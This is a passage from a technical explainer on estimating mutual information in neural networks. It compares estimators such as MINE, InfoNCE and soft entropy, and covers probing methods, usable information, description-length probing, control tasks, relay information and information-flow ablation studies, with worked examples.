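With exact averages, this quantity can never exceed I(X;T), and it equals I(X;T) when the score is the logarithm of p(x,t) / [p(x)p(t)].

The noisy cat neuron from the opening section shows how this works. Its output matches the label for 90% of real pairs but only 50% of false ones. The best score is therefore log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 for a match and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.322 for a mismatch. The average over real pairs is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531. Over false pairs, 2 to the power of the score averages 1, so the second term is zero. The estimate is 0.531 bits, which equals the true mutual information. A critic that gave every pair the same score would give an estimate of zero.

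In practice, researchers calculate both averages from samples. As Abdelaleem and his colleagues explain, the estimates then vary a lot from run to run and are no longer strict lower bounds. A few false pairs with very high scores can dominate the second average, and a sample may miss them. A flexible critic can also memorise the training pairs, which makes the estimate too high.

InfoNCE gives the critic a multiple-choice test instead. In a batch of K pairs, the critic scores each input against all K sets of activations, and the estimate is

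I(X;T) ≥ log K + average of log [exp f(xᵢ,tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(xᵢ,tⱼ)]

The fraction is the correct match's share of the total score, so it cannot exceed 1. Its logarithm therefore cannot exceed 0, and the estimate cannot exceed log K, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128 pairs. Abdelaleem and his colleagues saw InfoNCE level off there while the true value continued to rise. Reaching the 15.87 bits of the digit images would require all 60,000 images in each batch, and 3.6 billion scores per batch. InfoNCE is more stable than MINE, but near its ceiling the estimate mostly reflects the batch size.

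### Soft entropy for language models

Conklin and his colleagues needed a method that would run on large language models in a single pass. They used the soft-entropy estimator from *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025), which is a blurred form of binning:

1. Divide each activation vector by its length, so that it lies on a sphere of radius 1.
2. Choose n random points on the sphere. The language-model study used 100.
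3. Assign each vector partly to every point, with larger shares for points in a similar direction. The share for point wᵢ is exp(cos(z,wᵢ)/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z,wⱼ)/ε), where cos is the cosine of the angle between them.
4. Average the shares over all the vectors, which gives one probability for each point.
5. Calculate the entropy of those probabilities.

To obtain mutual information, one repeats the last two steps, averaging the shares and computing the entropy, for each value of X, such as each token, and subtracts the average of those entropies from the total. Suppose there are two points and two equally common tokens, and the first token has shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in the points while the second has 0.1 and 0.9. The overall average is 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each token alone has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the estimated mutual information is 0.531 bits. The true value is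 1 bit because the tokens have different activations, but the soft shares lower the estimate as noise would.

The temperature ε sets the amount of blurring. Directions in high-dimensional space tend to look equally far apart, so Conklin and his colleagues adjust ε to the number of dimensions. For n points in d dimensions, they set it to roughly 1/√(2d ln n), which is about 0.005 for 100 points in 5,120 dimensions.

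The method needs only cosines and averages, and researchers can choose the points before processing any text. But it ignores the length of each vector, so it misses any information in the length. With 100 points, the entropy is at most 6.64 bits, whatever the layer contains. Conklin and his colleagues divide their entropies by this maximum, so the values they report are between 0 and 1 and are not in bits.

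Halving the number of points changed the estimated values but not their overall pattern during training. Estimates based on one to three consecutive tokens stabilized after about 5,000 samples. Sequences of four tokens were often too rare to give reliable estimates, and some of those estimates violated a theoretical bound.

### The log N limit

The ceiling on InfoNCE is a special case of a more general limit. McAllester and Stratos proved that any high-confidence lower bound on mutual information that makes no assumptions about the distribution cannot grow faster than log N, where N is the number of samples.

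*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why high mutual information is hard to estimate from limited samples. In its example, X is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and Y is a label for which of n equal intervals X falls in, so their mutual information is log n. N samples contain at most N different labels, so without further assumptions they give no basis for an estimate above log N. That limit is about 10 bits for a thousand samples and 20 bits for a million, and an estimate of 40 bits would need about a trillion.

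One can go beyond this limit by making assumptions about the data. For example, if X and T are Gaussian with correlation ρ, then I(X;T) = −½ log(1 − ρ²), so only ρ has to be estimated. But as ρ approaches 1, tiny errors in ρ, including those from rounding, can produce large errors in the information. Foresti and colleagues calculate that if ρ is one millionth below 1, about the precision of 32-bit arithmetic, the information is 6.56 nats, or 9.5 bits. Their estimates levelled off near that value.

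Abdelaleem and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that a few underlying variables account for the relationship. The number of samples needed then depends on those variables rather than on the number of neurons or pixels. In synthetic tests, they obtained reliable estimates for 500-dimensional data from as few as 256 samples. They also repeat each estimate on smaller parts of the data. If the estimate drifts as the sample shrinks, the full sample is probably too small too, so they flag the estimate as unreliable. This check takes little extra work and would be useful in the many studies of neural networks that report only a single estimate.

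### How accurate are the estimators?

Foresti and colleagues compared estimators on data for which they knew the answer. In one test, they paired images of the same class but otherwise chose them independently, so the two images had only their class in common. For ten equally common classes, the information is 2.3 nats, the same as 3.32 bits. In another, they varied the brightness of paired digits so that the two brightness levels shared a known amount of information. The errors, in nats, were as follows:

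| Estimator | Raw digits, shared class (true value 2.3) | Raw digits, shared brightness (true value 5.0) | Photos reduced to 16 numbers, shared class (true value 2.3) | Photos reduced to 512 numbers, shared class (true value 2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | too slow | too slow | 0.00 | too slow |
| MINE | 0.40 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| InfoNCE | too slow | too slow | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE-C | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.12 | unstable |

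MINDE-C learns to remove noise from one variable, with and without access to the other, and calculates the mutual information from the difference. It did best on raw images with high mutual information, but was the least accurate of the four on the 16-number data. On simple, low-dimensional synthetic data, nearest-neighbour methods beat MINE and InfoNCE, especially when the true information was high. Foresti and colleagues concluded that there is "no universal winner".

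Reducing the photos first had a larger effect than most of the differences between methods. MINE and InfoNCE were almost exact on the reduced photos but failed completely on the raw ones. This is encouraging for someone studying a wide layer, but the reduction may discard the information of interest. A small error in the last two columns means only that an estimator correctly measured the information in the reduced data.

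### Which comparisons survive a biased estimate?

Researchers often accept that the absolute values of their estimates are wrong and rely on comparisons. This works if the estimates being compared have the same bias, but often they don't. True mutual information does not change when someone rescales a layer reversibly, but most estimates do. For example, doubling a ReLU layer's activations and halving the next layer's weights leaves the network's output unchanged but moves the activations into different bins. More elaborate methods are also sensitive to reversible changes. Foresti and colleagues tested MINDE-C on two 64-dimensional datasets that each had 128 nats of mutual information and differed only in a reversible transformation of each variable. It estimated about 100 nats for one and 50 for the other.

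Comparisons between layers are risky for the same reason. If the output of the tanh neuron at w = 1 feeds into a second tanh neuron with a weight of 5, the same two bins give an estimate of 0 bits for the first neuron and 0.811 bits for the second. The second neuron appears to have created information, but both carry 2 bits. Comparing a narrow layer with a wide one, or a tanh network with a ReLU network, mixes real differences with differences in bias. So does comparing early training with late training if the activations have grown in between.

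Comparisons are safer when the researcher keeps the sample size, number of neurons and range of activations fixed, and when the result holds across different bin sizes or noise levels. Ranking single neurons by their information about a label is among the safer uses, because one neuron and ten labels produce few combinations of values, and 60,000 images are plenty to estimate how often each occurs.

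A bound limits mutual information from one side only. To show that one layer holds more information than another, a valid lower bound for the first must exceed a valid upper bound for the second. MINE estimates only a lower bound, so if it gives 2 bits for one layer and 1 bit for another, the second layer may hold just as much information in a form that the critic failed to learn. Usable information includes this kind of limit in its definition, since it measures only what a stated family of predictors can extract.

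Goldfeld and his colleagues showed that a binned estimate of mutual information tracks how tightly a layer clusters its inputs. When the estimate falls during training while the true value stays constant, the network has not lost any information, but its activations for different inputs have moved into the same bins. In their experiments, these were mostly inputs of the same class.

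## What information can be read out of a layer?

Even when researchers cannot estimate the mutual information between a layer and a label, they can train a small model, called a probe, to predict the label from the layer's activations. To do this, they freeze the network's weights, run many labelled inputs through it and record the layer's activations. They train the probe on these activations and labels, then test it on new inputs. The probe is often just a weighted sum of the activations for each possible label. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, recommends simple probes for comparing many layers and components with little computation.

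Much of the debate about probing grew out of one task, predicting a word's part of speech. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love cheese", so a good prediction sometimes depends on context. Researchers usually probed two early language models, ELMo and BERT. Both first represent each word or word piece as an embedding, a list of numbers that doesn't depend on context, and their later layers add information from the rest of the sentence.

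### What a perfect probe would measure

A probe gives each label a probability. Its log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. This leads to a lower bound on mutual information:

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − log loss

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used this bound in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* to argue against simple probes. A better probe brings the bound closer to the true value, so they argued that anyone measuring mutual information should use the best probe they can train, however complicated it is. In their English data, the parts of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits and a probe on BERT's activations had a log loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations carried at least roughly 3.38 bits of information about part of speech.

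But a perfect probe would reveal little about BERT. By the data processing inequality, BERT's activations can't carry more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues argued that they don't carry less either, because different sentences almost certainly produce different activations. A perfect probe would therefore measure only how far an English sentence determines the parts of speech of its words.

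They also compared BERT with fastText, a set of word embeddings that don't depend on context, in eleven languages. BERT's estimated information about parts of speech was higher than fastText's in only five. In theory it could not be lower in any, since BERT's activations determine the word, so they attributed the shortfalls to limited training data. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's largest gain over fastText was 12% of the labels' entropy. They concluded that the field needed a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

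### Usable information

They acknowledged in a footnote that such a definition might already exist. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed V-information, or usable information, which depends on who is doing the predicting. The researcher first chooses a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Usable information is the amount by which the best achievable log loss falls when the predictors may see the representation:

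I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss the family V can achieve without seeing T, and H_V(Y|T) is the lowest it can achieve with T. The family must include predictors that ignore T, so seeing T cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, and usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, usable information is not symmetric, because predicting Y from T may be easy when predicting T from Y is hard.

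In the exclusive-or example from the opening section, the two tosses have 1 bit of mutual information with Y, and so does a neuron in a later layer that has computed their exclusive-or, but a linear predictor can use that information only from the neuron. A linear predictor on the tosses computes w₁A + w₂B + b and converts the result into a probability that Y is 1. Neither toss correlates with Y, and no choice of weights does better than a constant guess of 50%, which has a log loss of 1 bit, so the usable information is 0 bits. A linear predictor that reads the neuron can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information there is 1 bit.

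The rise can come before any single neuron outputs Y. For example, two ReLU neurons might output A + B and max(0, A + B − 1). Subtracting twice the second from the first gives Y in all four cases, so linear predictors extract 1 bit from the pair. They extract nothing from the first neuron alone, even though its value determines Y.

Usable information can therefore grow from layer to layer, and the data processing inequality does not apply to it. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, which makes the text far more useful to a reader who can't break the code. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) drew on this idea in *Conditional probing*. They accepted Pimentel and colleagues' argument from the data processing inequality but concluded that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information.

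Usable information can also fall. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Bürger and colleagues, who recorded a language model's activations on true and false statements. A linear classifier separated the two well in the early to middle layers, but not in the later layers. Such a classifier cannot show whether the later layers had lost the information or held it in a form that was not linearly separable.

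Usable information is easier to estimate in practice. Xu and colleagues proved an error bound that typically shrinks as 1/√N for N samples, provided the family is not too complex. However, a result holds only for the chosen family. In one of their experiments, they trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, but other families could often still extract it. A linear family is a reasonable default for interpretation, because each neuron in the next layer also starts by taking a weighted sum. Still, if linear probes fail to find a property, that is weak evidence that the layer lacks it.

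Usable information is an average over examples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that the value for a single example can be negative, which means that the predictor would have done better to ignore the input. If a predictor that ignores the input gives the correct label a probability of 50% and the probe gives it 25%, the value is −1 bit.

### Counting the effort of learning

Two layers may allow equally good predictions in the end, although a probe needs far more examples to learn from one than from the other. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, included this effort in the measurement. They imagined that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Their online code works like this:

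1. Alice sends a small first block of labels without using the activations, at log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

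The description length is the total number of bits used to encode the labels. Suppose there are 800 labels of four kinds, in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first block takes 200 bits, at 2 bits per label. If the log loss on the later blocks is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per label, they take 50, 40 and 40 bits, and the total is 330. For a less orderly layer, the losses might be 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1, and the total would be 590. Both probes end with the same loss, but the second total is larger because it includes higher losses on the second and third blocks.

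Voita and Titov compared probe accuracy with description length on ELMo, using real part-of-speech labels and random labels they assigned to each word. On the embedding layer, the probe scored 93.7% on the real labels and 96.3% on the random ones, so judging by accuracy alone, the embeddings would seem to represent the random labels better. But the description length was shorter for the real labels, at 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random ones.

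Voita and Titov also used a variational code, whose length includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The idea goes back to Hinton and van Camp in 1993. The method prunes the probe as it trains. On ELMo's first contextual layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each kept 55 and 35 neurons for the real labels, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

In another experiment, they replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random ones. A probe on the first contextual layer still identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained network. The description length rose from 192,000 bits with the trained weights to 294,000 with the random ones. High probe accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network learned a property during training, and researchers should report the score of an untrained network alongside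 it.

Usable information depends on how well the best predictor in a family performs, regardless of how much data it takes to find that predictor. Description length does depend on the amount of data, so one can compare total lengths only for the same set of labels.

### Checking what the probe has learned by itself

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random labels. In a control task for parts of speech, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

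On ELMo's first contextual layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe was only 0.1 points better at the real task but far better at memorising, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that learning a language involves memorisation too, so there is no reason to favour probes that are bad at it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different problem. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This gap, the probe's selectivity, made it look like the worst probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The probe has to recognise each word from the activations before it can recall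 the word's random tag, so the control score partly reflects how clearly the layer represents word identity, not just the probe's own capacity.

Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a check on high probe accuracy, and researchers have adapted them to newer models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies probes to activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B as they reasoned step by step. The probes predict whether patching, which means inserting a recorded activation into another run of the model, will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 for Llama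 and 0.263 for Qwen. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on outscored their controls.

*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) counts the bits a probe can store. A million random yes-or-no labels contain a million bits. If a probe's weights can store only 10,000 of them, its predictions carry at most 0.01 bits per label on average, which limits its accuracy to about 56%. The paper infers that when a small probe is highly accurate on a large task, the knowledge must already be in the model. This inference is too strong because real labels are not random. A small probe can learn a simple rule that links the input to the label, and even a model with random weights can pass on the features the probe needs, as ELMo did.

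Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, asks what a layer adds to a baseline. Suppose a layer represents the part of speech only for words used in an unusual way. A probe on that layer would do worse than a probe on the embeddings, which get most words right, and a simple comparison would suggest that the layer adds nothing. Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on the baseline B and another on B and the layer together. The difference in log loss estimates

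I_V(T→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,T)

Comparing separate probes for parts of speech gave ELMo's first and second contextual layers advantages of 0.20 and 0.16 bits over the embeddings. Conditional probing gave advantages of 0.22 and 0.20 bits. Much of the apparent decline between the two layers was therefore a loss of information that the embeddings already supplied.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) pairs a baseline of this kind with a ceiling, the best score that can be achieved from the full input. A probe score of 0.6 is impressive if the baseline is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.65, but much less so if they are 0.55 and 0.95.

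### How much irrelevant information reaches the output?

A model that answers a yes-or-no question about a picture could discard almost everything else in the picture by its last layer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. They showed pictures to three models that process both images and text (Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B) and asked whether a particular object was present. The pictures were ordinary photographs and computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects.

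They trained probes on the activations of every layer and on the logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token. The two highest logits usually belonged to "yes" and "no". They also used a "tuned lens", which translates each layer's activations into provisional logits, to follow the scores for those two answers through the network. These were the results of linear probes for Qwen3-VL-8B:

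| Source of the prediction | Colour of the object in question (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) | Person in a photograph (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12% | 2.00 | 50% |
| Best layer | 85% | 0.60 | 94% |
| "Yes" and "no" scores at every layer | 62% | 1.13 | 75% |
| Top 2 final logits | 14% | 1.78 | 50% |
| Top 70 or so final logits | 85% | 1.27 | 73% |
| Top 500 or so final logits | 85% | 0.84 | 92% |
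| The same, with only 20 visible per answer | 48% | 1.55 | 58% |

The number of other objects is the clearest evidence, because the questions never mentioned those objects. The colour result is harder to interpret because many questions named the colour, as in "yellow sphere", and a probe could have picked it up from the question. However, when Fedzechkina and colleagues analysed attributes that the question had left out, the probes still predicted them well above chance.

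The logits are calculated from the last layer, so anything a probe can extract from them must also be present in that layer. A probe needed more than two logits to recover most of the irrelevant information. The top two mainly reflected things that affected the answer, such as noise added to the image, and even the noise level was hard to predict from them in the artificial scenes, where the prediction error for Qwen fell only from 1.00 to 0.78.

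Probes can't show whether the models use this information to answer, but its availability alone can be a privacy risk, since many commercial services reveal the top 20 logits. Even with only these logits, probes trained on as few as 100 queries did better than chance in the two tasks that Fedzechkina and colleagues checked, and the improvement began to level off at around 5,000 queries.

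## Which neurons carry information from input to output, and does the network use it?

A hidden neuron contributes to a decision only if it responds to something in the input and passes it on to the output. A probe checks only the first condition. Hintze and Adami proposed a measure called relay information, which counts only the information that a set of hidden neurons shares with the input and the output at once. They tested it on the small digit classifier from the opening section, which has a single hidden layer of 20 neurons.

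### Relay information

Let X be the numeral in the picture, Ŷ the numeral that the network gives as its answer, and T the hidden layer. The information that all three share is the information between X and Ŷ, minus whatever X and Ŷ would still share for someone who knows T:

I(X;Ŷ;T) = I(X;Ŷ) − I(X;Ŷ|T)

The second term is zero. The output neurons receive nothing except the hidden layer's activations, so those activations determine the answer, and anyone who knows them has no uncertainty about Ŷ left for the numeral to reduce. In symbols, I(X;Ŷ|T) = H(Ŷ|T) − H(Ŷ|X,T) = 0 − 0, and therefore

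I(X;Ŷ;T) = I(X;Ŷ)

So all the information that the answer shares with the numeral passes through the hidden layer. If a classifier is right 96% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other numerals, this information amounts to 2.95 of a possible 3.32 bits.

To find out which neurons are responsible, Hintze and Adami divide the layer into two sets, a candidate set T_R and the remaining neurons T₀. Relay information is the three-way information for the candidates, given the state of the rest:

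I_R = I(X;Ŷ;T_R|T₀)

They condition on T₀ because a neuron that doesn't influence the output might copy one that does. It would then share information with both the input and the output without relaying any.

The formula simplifies in the same way as before. T_R and T₀ together are the whole layer, which determines the answer, so

I_R = I(X;Ŷ|T₀)

The relay information of a set of hidden neurons is the information that the numeral and the answer still share once the state of every other hidden neuron is known. It is never negative, unlike three-way information in general, which can be negative when variables are synergistic.

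For example, suppose a network classifies the numerals 0 to 3 perfectly, and all four are equally common. Neuron A holds the first binary digit of the numeral, B holds the second, and C is a copy of A. Since the answer always equals the numeral, the relay information of a set is simply the uncertainty about the numeral that the other neurons leave:

| Candidate set | Other neurons | Relay information |
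|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | none | 2 bits |
| A and B | C | 1 bit |
| A and C | B | 1 bit |
| B and C | A | 1 bit |
| A | B and C | 0 bits |
| B | A and C | 1 bit |
| C | A and B | 0 bits |

Neuron A scores zero because C supplies the same digit. A would score zero even if C had no outgoing weights and the output depended entirely on A, because the formula includes the neurons' activations but not their outgoing connections.

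If a single neuron has positive relay information, the network uses that neuron. The other neurons do not determine the answer, so there must be two pictures for which they are all in the same state but the answers differ, and only the neuron in question can account for the difference. Zero relay information is much less informative, because the neuron could be idle or have a duplicate. Both conclusions assume exact activations, but Hintze and Adami had to work with rounded ones.

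### Removing one neuron at a time

Twenty neurons form 1,048,575 non-empty sets, and each additional neuron roughly doubles the number. Hintze and Adami therefore use a greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step and never revisits it:

1. Put all the neurons in T_R and leave T₀ empty.
2. Try moving each neuron in turn to T₀, and calculate the relay information of those that remain.
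3. Make permanent the move that leaves the most relay information. The neuron that moves is the one that contributed least.
4. Repeat until only one neuron is left in T_R.

The search tries 20 moves, then 19, and so on down to 1, for a total of 210 evaluations. It produces one candidate set of each size.

Redundancy can make the search fail. In the example above, moving any one of the three neurons leaves 1 bit, so the first step is a tie. If the search moves A first, it can then move C without losing information and end with B, the best single neuron. If it moves B first, it ends with A or C, which scores zero. Hintze and Adami describe a similar case, in which three neurons jointly hold the information and two others hold all of it again. According to them, dropping any one of the five loses nothing, because the other group is still complete, and chance determines whether the search ends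 with the group of three or the group of two. The search could follow every tied option instead of choosing one, but this takes much longer, and they did not try it.

They also offer a proof that greedy removal is safe without redundancy, by showing that removing two neurons loses at least as much information as removing either one. However, the proof is about the information the kept neurons carry about the output, without conditioning on the discarded ones, so it does not directly apply to relay information. The search also assumes that a set never has more relay information than a larger set that contains it. This is true of a perfect classifier, since knowing more of the other neurons can only reduce the uncertainty about the numeral on average, but it can fail for a poor one. For example, if the output is the exclusive-or of a neuron that holds the label and a neuron that holds random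 noise, the pair relays no information, but the first neuron relays 1 bit given the second.

### The digit experiment

Hintze and Adami trained the ordinary network on all ten numerals until it reached 96% accuracy. They also built a control in which they knew every neuron's function. For each numeral, they trained a separate network with two hidden neurons to distinguish it from the other nine, to 98% accuracy. They then combined the ten small networks into one with 20 hidden neurons, setting the weights between the small networks to zero.

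They measured relay information for each numeral separately, using two yes-or-no variables, such as whether the picture showed a 4 and whether the network answered 4. If the ten numerals are equally common, each variable has at most 0.469 bits of entropy, so no set of neurons can relay more than that.

In the control, the search found the right pair of neurons for each numeral, apart from some sampling noise. In the ordinary network, the information for each numeral was spread over many neurons, and the sets for different numerals overlapped, so no numeral had its own module. Removing a single neuron often had little effect, even if the search had identified it as a relay. Hintze and Adami call this spread of information "smearing" and attribute it to the usual training method, which adjusts all the weights at once.

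They then compared the greedy search's choice with every possible set, and fewer than 0.9% of sets matched or beat it. The greedy search took about 30 seconds on a desktop computer, while the exhaustive search took about 24 hours.

Finally, Hintze and Adami tested whether the network depended on the sets with high relay information. They ablated sets of neurons by fixing their activations at zero. They chose zero because random values would still spread through the network, and fixing a neuron at 1 would have no effect if its activation was always 1. Larger sets tend to carry more information, and disabling them tends to do more damage, so Hintze and Adami regressed the ablation effect on both relay information and set size. They report that relay information explained at least 75% of the variance in the ablation effect in the control and at least 45% in the ordinary network, and that its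 influence was significantly stronger than that of set size.

These are good results, but the percentages come from a regression that also included set size, so relay information may not explain the full percentages. The statistical significance means little, because the data points are overlapping sets of the same 20 neurons, and with a million data points almost any difference would be significant. The drop from 75% to 45% matters more. The measure worked best in the network whose structure the researchers had built in, and less well in the one that learned its structure.

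### Scale and coarse-graining

Hintze and Adami reduced every neuron to two states, "high" and "low", using a clustering method to split its activations into two groups. Two states can't represent all three levels of a neuron that responds weakly to a 3, moderately to a 5 and strongly to an 8.

Some rounding is unavoidable because the network is deterministic. With exact activations, the other 19 neurons would almost always identify the individual picture, and so its numeral. The remaining neuron would have nothing to add, so its relay information would be zero. But the network calculates its answer from the exact values, so the rounded activations no longer determine that answer. The three-way information may then be less than I(X;Ŷ), and a positive score is evidence, but not proof, that the network uses the neuron. The strength of that evidence depends on how much information the rounding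 discarded.

Undersampling is the other worry. A standard approximation for the bias of an entropy estimate is

bias ≈ (M − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where M is the number of possible states and N is the number of samples. With 2²⁰ states and 60,000 pictures, the formula gives 12.6 bits, far more than the quantity of interest. Hintze and Adami reply that training makes the hidden layer settle into very few states. They measured its entropy at 3.319 bits, equivalent to about ten equally common states, for which the bias is negligible. That figure is surprisingly low for a network that still misclassifies 4% of the pictures, and the argument would not carry over to a network whose hidden layer distinguishes many more things than ten numerals.

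They estimate that a greedy search could handle a layer of 1,000 neurons in 24 hours, but they did not test a layer that large. The 24-hour figure accounts only for the number of steps. A layer that size would probably also need many more pictures for each estimate to be reliable.

### Following single connections

Davis, Bhatt and colleagues had tried a simpler approach that looks at pairs of neurons. Davis, Bhatt and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, introduced Neural Information Flow, which estimates the mutual information between each neuron and each neuron in the next layer. To score how much an input feature matters for a class, one multiplies the values along every path between them and adds up the products:

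score = Σ over paths (product of the information on each link)

The method produces a readable map of a network. On a data set of iris flowers, for example, only three of the five neurons in the last hidden layer were important to the prediction, and the other two were always at zero.

However, successive links may carry different information. Suppose a neuron takes four values that encode both the colour and the shape of an object. It might share 1 bit about colour with a neuron before it and 1 bit about shape with a neuron after it. The product is 1, although the earlier and later neurons share no information. A pairwise measure also misses information that neurons carry only in combination, as when an output is the exclusive-or of two inputs.

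The evidence for the scores is weak as well. Davis and colleagues compared the scores with the raw mutual information between input and class, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the gap between two distributions. Their method had the largest possible gap, 1.0, with a p-value of 0.011. This is evidence that the two distributions differ, but they took it as a sign that the distributions were probably the same. A rival method, Integrated Gradients, had a gap of only 0.25.

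### Does flow predict the effect of an intervention?

*Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) examines whether researchers can predict the effects of changing a network by only observing it. The researchers had brain surgery and electrical stimulation in mind, where doctors can try only a few sites, but they tested the idea on artificial networks, where an experimenter can try every site.

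They define the flow of a "message" M through a neuron as the most that the neuron can add to what any group of other neurons in its layer already reveals about M:

F(neuron) = max over groups G of I(M; neuron | G)

Because the group may be empty, the measure includes ordinary mutual information. It also includes information that appears only when neurons are combined. In the exclusive-or example, each neuron has a flow of 1 bit. The flow on a connection is the neuron's flow multiplied by the size of the connection's weight, a step described as heuristic. Finding the maximum takes a lot of computation. There are 32 groups to check for one neuron in a layer of six, and 524,288 for one in Hintze and Adami's layer of 20.

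Venkatesh and colleagues give two counterexamples to the idea that flow and effect must accompany each other. One is a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, as in the opening section. Removing it doesn't change the network's output, however large its flow.

In the other, a neuron carries no information about M but controls whether M gets through. Let M be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let W be an independent variable that is 0 half the time and −2 the other half. A ReLU neuron in the next layer adds them and supplies the output:

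output = max(0, M + W)

When W is 0, the output equals M. When W is −2, the sum is negative and the output is 0 whatever M is. W is independent of M, and remains so after conditioning on M, so the neuron that holds W has zero flow. The intact network transmits 0.311 bits about M. Although the W neuron has zero flow, removing it raises this to the full 1 bit, because W is then in effect always 0 and the output always equals M.

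So there can be no general theorem that flow predicts effect. But contrived cases don't show how often the prediction fails in networks that people train in practice, so Venkatesh and colleagues ran experiments. They trained small networks on biased data and tracked two kinds of information at once: information about the correct label, which makes the network accurate, and information about a protected attribute such as sex, which makes it biased.

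To estimate the information, they trained a classifier to predict each message from a group of neurons and converted its accuracy into bits. For an evenly split yes-or-no attribute, 90% accuracy means the neurons carry at least 0.531 bits, as with the noisy cat neuron. They estimated conditional information as the difference between two of these minimums, so that estimate can be higher or lower than the true value.

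On synthetic data, they trained 100 networks with three hidden neurons each and removed every connection in turn. Removing a connection tended to reduce bias more when it carried more flow about the attribute, and to reduce accuracy more when it carried more flow about the label. The trend was clear, but a straight line explained only a modest part of the variation.

They then gradually weakened the connections or neurons with the highest ratio of attribute flow to label flow. Bias fell by almost 10 percentage points, and accuracy fell by about 2 points. When they reversed the ratio as a control, accuracy held steady for a while before it fell, and bias rose. This shows that the original drop in bias did not come simply from damaging the network.

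The results were similar for networks that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had skewed the sample so that high incomes were twice as common among men as among women. Removing whole neurons worked better than removing the same number of separate connections.

The weakest result came from the largest network, a digit classifier with 30 hidden neurons in five layers of six. The trade-off between bias and accuracy looked much as before, but the amount of flow on a single connection correlated only weakly with the effect of removing it, and the correlations were not consistently significant. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that no single connection matters much in "such a large network". If they are right, removing a single connection from a modern network, which is far larger, will almost never have a measurable effect, and researchers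 will have to look for the relation between flow and effect in groups of components.

### Within a layer and across layers

A similar disagreement about single neurons depended on which neurons researchers compared. Morcos and colleagues (2018) reported that neurons that respond selectively to one class, or carry much information about the class, are no more important than others, and that removing them may even help. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, repeated this kind of test on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and colour photographs. They averaged results across 50 trained networks in each setting, or 35 for the photographs.

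They reduced each neuron to two states and calculated its entropy, its mutual information with the class, and its "Kullback-Leibler selectivity". Selectivity is the largest divergence between the neuron's behaviour for any one class and its behaviour overall, so it picks out neurons that respond to a particular class. A neuron that switches on for every 7 and nothing else carries only 0.469 bits about the numeral, but its selectivity is 3.32 bits.

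They then ablated neurons cumulatively, from the lowest score up or from the highest down, and compared the errors with those from ablation in random order. They did this cumulatively because most of their networks were so redundant that removing a single neuron rarely had any visible effect.

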